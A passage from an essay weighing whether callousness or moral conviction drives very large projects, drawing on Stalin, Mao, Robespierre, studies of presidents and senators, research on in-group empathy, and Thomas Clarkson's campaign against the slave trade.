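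The size of a project may also change how much callousness harms its leader. A manager with a team of ten can replace the two people he has betrayed. Someone who runs an organisation of 100,000 depends on deputies whom he can't supervise, and if they distrust him they can hide a great deal from him. But he can also pay them more than anyone else would, and he has enough power to frighten them. The workplace studies can't show whether these advantages outweigh the deputies' distrust, because hardly any of the people studied had that much money or power.

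To learn whether callousness helps people succeed on a very large scale, researchers would need to measure it before anyone became famous, then track who succeeded. More biographies of ruthless founders wouldn't be enough, since biographers choose people who succeeded, and success may have made some of them ruthless. If one person in 30,000 succeeds on this scale, researchers would have to start with about 1.5 million people to end up with 50 successes. In a country that gave every conscript a personality test, they could link the old scores to later records of who founded large companies or ran large institutions. A cheaper method would be to start with founders who had applied to the same investors in the same year. Researchers could score recordings of their first interviews for callousness and boldness separately, then compare the few whose companies became enormous with those whose companies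 failed or stayed small.

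## Whether callousness or conviction drives large political projects

Some of the largest political projects, including very destructive ones, have come from people who cared a great deal about others. Yet if callous people do achieve enormous things, they should be easiest to find in politics. A ruler can have power over hundreds of millions of people, and what he starts may outlast him by generations, while hardly anyone in the workplace studies had power over more than a few hundred.

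### Tyrants who could wait

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with strong dark traits have often won great power and used it to cause catastrophes, with Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main cases. Stalin turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, and all three men put huge resources into getting people to worship them.

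Althaus and Baumann don't expect the typical imprisoned psychopath to gain much political power. They worry most about people who are callous, grandiose and deceitful but can control their impulses, a combination they call "strategic malevolence". Cleckley's patient Max got into a bar fight after the hospital released him. A strategic man in his place would have stayed sober, joined a political party and stayed friendly with the rival he planned to destroy ten years later.

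Such people can fool even experienced politicians. Harry Truman said he thought Stalin would keep his agreements, though Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that leaders sometimes say such things to please an ally.

A historian might object that ideology, war and economic collapse matter more than one man's character. Althaus and Baumann accept that ideology has probably mattered more, but point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. The comparison is loose, because Khrushchev had helped to carry out Stalin's purges and later governed in calmer times. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken provided better evidence in 2005 that individual rulers matter. They studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth often changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies,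 but the study doesn't show which of the leaders' traits made the difference.

Someone can also do great harm without achieving their goals. Hitler's promised thousand-year empire lasted twelve years. Mao ruled until he died, but within a few years his successors broke up the communes he had forced on the peasants. Of the three, only Stalin left much of what he had wanted to build, an industrial state with nuclear weapons that lasted 38 years after his death. Stalin and Mao are still strong counterexamples to Hobbes, because they betrayed one ally after another and found enough people to serve them for decades.

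### Callous people who believed in something

*What is malevolence?*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people with dark traits can also have sincere moral convictions. Before the revolution, Stalin repeatedly risked his life and went to prison and Siberian exile for communism, when hardly anyone could have expected the communists to win. If he had cared only about his career, he could have chosen a safer one. The historian Stephen Kotkin, who has studied the Bolsheviks' private records, reports that they used the same Marxist language behind closed doors as in public.

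The political scientist Betty Glad, however, suggests that tyrants may lack real commitment both to their comrades and to the values they proclaim, in passages that appear in Talentcel and Narcissism Research's blog post *Part 2; Narcissism and Deliberate Withholding*. But a tyrant could lack the first commitment and still have the second. Stalin could have believed in communism without caring about any particular communist, much as the callous mathematician cares about her theorem without caring about other people.

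Conviction may even separate tyrants who have large goals from those who don't. In a book extract published by the British Psychological Society, Peter Devlin draws on the political theorist Waller Newell, who divides tyrants into three types: those who treat the country as their private property, reformers who seize power to modernise it, and those who would kill millions to bring about a perfect society. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for three decades, was the first type. He became immensely rich while the roads fell apart. He got what he wanted but built little that needed decades of planning, much as Singer would expect of a man who lived for his own pleasure.

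### When nobody can contradict the ruler

Glad (2002), in *Why Tyrants Go Too Far*, asks why tyrants so often undermine themselves once they have won power. She thinks the best explanation is severe narcissism combined with a weak conscience. These traits may help a tyrant rise, and they damage his judgement less while his power is limited. Once his power is secure, he becomes worse at telling fantasy from fact. His behaviour grows erratic, he has trouble reaching his goals, and he suspects more and more people of plotting against him.

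Rosenthal notes that psychological histories of grandiose leaders often credit the same arrogance with both their rise and their fall. This explains very little, because arrogance could then account for any outcome. Glad partly avoids this problem by saying when arrogance should start to harm a leader. If she is right, a tyrant's judgement should get worse as his rivals disappear.

A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that people stop telling a dangerous ruler the truth. Suppose a general learns that the army has half the fuel the ruler thinks it has. If the last man to bring bad news went to prison, the general will report that supplies are satisfactory. The ruler may then order a disastrous attack even if he is thinking as clearly as ever. Callousness is still part of the cause, but it works through other people's fear rather than the ruler's fantasies.

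### Stalin and the German invasion

By 1941 Stalin had ruled without a serious rival for more than ten years, so the German invasion that June is a good test of Glad's argument. Warnings reached him from Churchill, Soviet spies and even the German ambassador in Moscow. A few days before the attack, his security chief sent him a report from a source inside the German air force. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the source a "disinformer". On 22 June more than three million German and allied soldiers crossed the border, and the Soviet air force lost over a thousand aircraft on the first day, most of them on the ground.

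David Murphy, a former CIA officer, argues in *What Stalin Knew* (2005) that fear distorted the intelligence Stalin received. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until 1940, was willing to contradict Stalin. Stalin dismissed him, and the secret police shot him the following year. Proskurov's successor, Filipp Golikov, passed on many of the warnings but advised in March 1941 that talk of war that spring was probably British or German disinformation. Stalin had also badly weakened his army in the purges of 1937 and 1938, when his police killed three of its five marshals and arrested or dismissed tens of thousands of officers.

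The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), finds Stalin's mistake more reasonable. Stalin doubted that Hitler would start a second war before finishing the one with Britain. He expected Germany to make demands first, and he suspected the British of trying to drag him into the fighting. Some warnings had given dates that passed without an attack. His suspicion of Britain came partly from Marxism, which taught him to expect capitalist powers to plot against the Soviet Union, so conviction as well as arrogance misled him. Franklin Roosevelt had not shot any of his intelligence officers, but he was also taken by surprise, at Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

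Stalin's behavior after the invasion fits Glad's account less well. In the passages that Talentcel and Narcissism Research quotes, she says that he stayed in complete seclusion for a week. The log of visitors to his Kremlin office, which Russian archivists published in the 1990s, shows that he was meeting ministers and generals from the first morning. He did withdraw to his country house for about two days at the end of June, after the Germans took Minsk. When his colleagues came to ask him to lead a new war cabinet, one of them, Anastas Mikoyan, thought Stalin looked as though he expected them to arrest him, but they needed or feared him too much to do that.

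In September 1941 Stalin refused to let his armies retreat from Kiev until it was too late, and the Germans claimed more than 600,000 prisoners. But from the autumn of 1942 he gave his best generals more freedom and took their advice more often. Geoffrey Roberts argues in *Stalin's Wars* (2006) that Stalin learned from his mistakes and became a highly effective war leader. His power over the people around him hadn't shrunk, so on Glad's theory his judgement should have stayed poor. Perhaps it improved because defeats by the German army showed him mistakes that nobody in Moscow dared to point out.

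Some people think ruthlessness saved the Soviet regime. Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's foreign minister, said in old age that the terror of 1937 had been necessary because it left no traitors to help the Germans. The state also moved more than 1,500 factories east ahead of the German advance and shot soldiers who fled. It accepted losses that might have led another government to surrender, and it survived more pressure than the tsar's government, which collapsed in 1917.

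Molotov's argument is weak. The police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, most of whom had never plotted anything, and hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens served with the German forces anyway. The case for wartime harshness is better, though the effects of that harshness are hard to separate from those of German conduct. Soviet soldiers who learned how the Germans starved their prisoners had a strong reason to keep fighting, whatever they thought of Stalin.

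On balance, Stalin's callousness probably helped him survive a disaster that it had also made worse. But his callousness may also have shortened his life. Late in 1952 the police arrested his physician over an imaginary plot by doctors. When Stalin had a stroke the following March, he lay on the floor for hours because his guards were afraid to go into his room.

### Diagnosing the dead

Stalin never took a personality test, so biographers infer his traits from his actions, from memoirs by people who hated or feared him, and from records he partly falsified. They also do this knowing how many people he killed. If they call him callous because of the purges and then explain the purges by his callousness, their reasoning is circular. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm and overlook them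 in leaders who did good.

Calling a politician a psychopath can be misleading. Stalin, for example, had few of the impulsive traits that count towards a diagnosis, and he waited years to destroy some of his rivals. An article from the British Psychological Society urges caution about applying the word to politicians, partly because popular books have led people to use it too freely.

Choosing cases by their outcome creates another problem, because even if most tyrants were callous, we wouldn't know how callous people generally fare in politics. To find out whether callousness helped Stalin win, we would have to compare him with the people he beat. Leon Trotsky, his main rival after Lenin died, had ordered executions in the civil war and defended terror in print. Stalin's advantages were control of party appointments, patience, and a talent for seeming more moderate than he was. Willingness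 to kill was too common among the Bolshevik leaders to give any of them much advantage over the others, though it may have helped the party as a whole against gentler opponents.

### Presidents and senators

Researchers have better measurements of leaders in democracies, although these leaders are much less extreme. In 2012 Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues estimated the psychopathic traits of 42 American presidents, up to George W. Bush. More than a hundred biographers and other experts had filled in personality questionnaires about the presidents they knew best. The researchers converted the answers into scores for fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and impulsive antisociality, which covers selfishness, exploitation and poor self-control. They compared these scores with historians' rankings and records of what each president had done.

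Presidents higher in fearless dominance got better ratings for leadership, persuasion and handling crises, and started more projects. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on fearless dominance. Impulsive antisociality had little connection with historians' ratings, but presidents who scored higher on it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour by their staff.

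So the presidents' advantage came from boldness, not from exploiting people. Hindsight may explain part of even that result, because an expert who admires Roosevelt's achievements may remember him as more fearless than he was. Historians also tend to reward dramatic presidencies, because a war that a president quietly prevents gives them less to write about than one he wins.

Maryann Gallagher and Susan Allen compared presidents on altruism, a trait that covers concern for others. According to Althaus and Baumann, the 2014 study found that more altruistic presidents were less likely to use military force. How this affects a president's larger goals depends on whether the wars he avoids were worth fighting.

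In a 2016 study, Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues coded how 151 U.S. senators spoke and moved in televised speeches, looking for signs of virtues such as courage and wisdom, and of vices such as psychopathy. They measured influence by how many colleagues co-sponsored each senator's bills. Senators who showed more virtue gained influence after they took on leadership roles, while those who showed more vice, especially psychopathy, gained no influence or lost some.

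This fits the argument that large goals need allies, since a senator can't pass a law alone and has to work with the same people for years. But a brief speech is weak evidence of character. Senators rehearse their speeches, and the kind of strategic person Althaus and Baumann describe would presumably learn to look humane on camera, so the study may have identified senators who were bad at hiding their coldness.

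Even so, dark traits don't seem to keep people out of politics. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2022 study of candidates for German state parliaments, who answered six questions about the common core of the dark traits. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a 1-to-5 scale. Candidates differ from students in age and much else, so politics may attract people with dark traits less strongly than the gap suggests.

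Such people are not rare. The post also describes a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, in which nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Many were probably thinking of one hated person and would never act on the wish, but a politician who promises to punish an enemy will find some people willing to listen.

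### Pity and the guillotine

Maximilien Robespierre seems to have started out unusually tender-hearted. As a young politician, he argued for abolishing the death penalty. In July 1793 he joined the Committee of Public Safety, which governed France during the Terror. By the time his colleagues overthrew him a year later, revolutionary courts had sentenced about 17,000 people to death.

Hannah Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), thinks Robespierre's pity for the poor helped make him cruel. Pity, she writes, "has proved to possess a greater capacity for cruelty than cruelty itself." She distinguishes it from compassion, which responds to the suffering of one particular person. Pity is sorrow for a whole mass of people, felt from a distance. Because the misery of the poor has no limit, she argues, neither does the pity, and anyone who stands in the way of relief starts to look like a criminal.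 The revolutionary sees himself as a surgeon who cuts off a diseased limb to save the patient.

Bloom complains that feeling for one person makes us overlook the many. Arendt has nearly the opposite worry, that people moved by the suffering of a multitude lose sight of the individuals in it. A judge who weeps for "the people" may barely notice the frightened baker in the dock. Her argument therefore challenges Bloom's hope that a more distant compassion will be safer. She prefers solidarity, a settled commitment to people's common dignity, which can include the rich and strong as well as the poor. Solidarity is close to moral concern, and unlike pity, it gives the judge a reason to care what happens to the baker.

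Her explanation leaves out much of the history, though. France was at war with most of its neighbours, and several regions were in revolt. The historian Donald Greer calculated in 1935 that about 70% of official executions took place in the west and south-east, where the fighting was worst. Fear of defeat and treason would explain that pattern better than pity would. Nor can anyone now check how much Robespierre felt for the poor, only how often he spoke of them. Arendt's account works better as a description of how a caring person could talk himself into killing than as an explanation of why so many died.

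### Caring for one's own side

Psychologists have found a more ordinary way that concern for others can make people harsh. In a 2017 paper, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe measured how much people felt for members of their own group and, separately, for members of another group. They asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about refugees and Greeks about Germans.

In all three countries, people who felt more for the other group were more willing to help it and less willing to let it come to harm. People who felt more for their own group were less willing to help the other group and more willing to let it suffer. This held after the researchers controlled for people's general empathic concern. These results suggest that if two Hungarians care equally about refugees, the one who is more moved by the troubles of fellow Hungarians will tend to support harsher treatment of refugees.

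In 2020, Elizabeth Simas and colleagues reported something similar about American politics. People with more empathic concern had a larger gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other party. They were also more biased towards their own side when judging political disputes.

These studies measured attitudes and small decisions, so they can't show that empathy causes wars. But they do suggest that a leader could use empathy to build support for violence by persuading people that outsiders are hurting someone they love, without having to make them callous. For example, a speech about a murdered child from the speaker's own nation may do more to start a massacre than one praising cruelty.

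They also make it harder to classify a political movement as caring or callous. Someone may nurse wounded comrades all night and burn a village in the morning, and caring more about those comrades wouldn't stop him.

### Devotion below, ruthlessness above

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* examines cases where such loyalty becomes a rigid doctrine. It defines a fanatic as someone who is certain of being right, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It concludes that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust and Stalin's killings. One exception is Leopold II's rule over the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed.

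The count depends on many judgement calls, as noted in the post, and the definition of "fanatic" biases it. If the definition includes willingness to use violence, fanatics are bound to appear often in a list of mass killings. The more useful finding is that many participants had motives other than personal gain. Some fanatics volunteer for suicide missions, for example, which selfish people don't usually do.

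The post also distinguishes the leaders of such movements, who almost always show strong dark traits, from their followers, who are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Mao's Red Guards pledged to defend him to the death, though he did little to earn such loyalty from them personally. So callousness and conviction may not be competing explanations, because a callous leader can rely on other people's devotion to carry out a huge project.

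A tyrant's followers can trust him without believing that he cares about them, as long as they believe that he serves the cause. Hume's knave has to win over each partner separately, but a tyrant with a doctrine can rely on the trust that millions of people already place in it.

Conviction of this kind helps a movement because its members will endure hardship for decades and its enemies take its threats seriously. But certainty makes members bad at noticing mistakes. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a plan to industrialise China at great speed, led to one of the deadliest famines in history. The Nazis drove out Jewish physicists and distrusted their theories, which held back the German atomic programme. Fanatics also struggle to keep allies who disagree with them on any point. Strong conviction is possible without fanaticism. The post gives the example of Martin Luther King, who held views that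 were radical for his time but built coalitions, stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

### Sixty years against slavery

Thomas Clarkson's campaign against the slave trade lasted longer than the rule of any of these tyrants. In 1785, aged 25, he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, but what he read horrified him. He later wrote that some nights he never closed his "eye-lids for grief". After winning, he stopped on the road to London and decided that if the essay was true, somebody should end the trade.

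Two years later, Clarkson helped found a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. The members hated slavery itself, but they decided to attack only the trade because they thought Parliament might agree to that. This meant leaving hundreds of thousands of people enslaved in the British colonies for the time being. Clarkson's choice suggests that empathy doesn't always make people choose immediate relief over a larger plan.

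Clarkson then rode about 35,000 miles in seven years, collecting evidence. He bought shackles and thumbscrews in Liverpool to show people what the ships carried. Defenders of the trade said it trained men for the navy, so he also gathered records on some 20,000 sailors and found that the trade killed them in large numbers. He knew how to appeal to members of Parliament who cared nothing for Africans but could still worry about British seamen.

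By 1794 the work had broken Clarkson's health, and he withdrew to the Lake District for almost a decade. This is the danger that Singer and Klimecki describe, since distress on such a scale is hard to live with for long. But his concern outlasted the breakdown. He returned to the campaign before Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, kept working until it passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and at 80 opened an international convention against slavery elsewhere. A man who cared less might have kept his health, but he would have had little reason to join the campaign and even less to return to it.

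Clarkson didn't succeed alone. William Wilberforce led the fight in Parliament, Olaudah Equiano told the public what slavery had done to him, and enslaved people in the Caribbean rebelled, many of them dying as a result. Clarkson's concern for strangers probably made it easier to work with such different people, though we can't prove this from the record. Like Stalin, he is also an example chosen because he succeeded. Parliament rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. If it had kept rejecting it, Clarkson might now be as obscure as the revolutionaries who died in Siberia before 1917.
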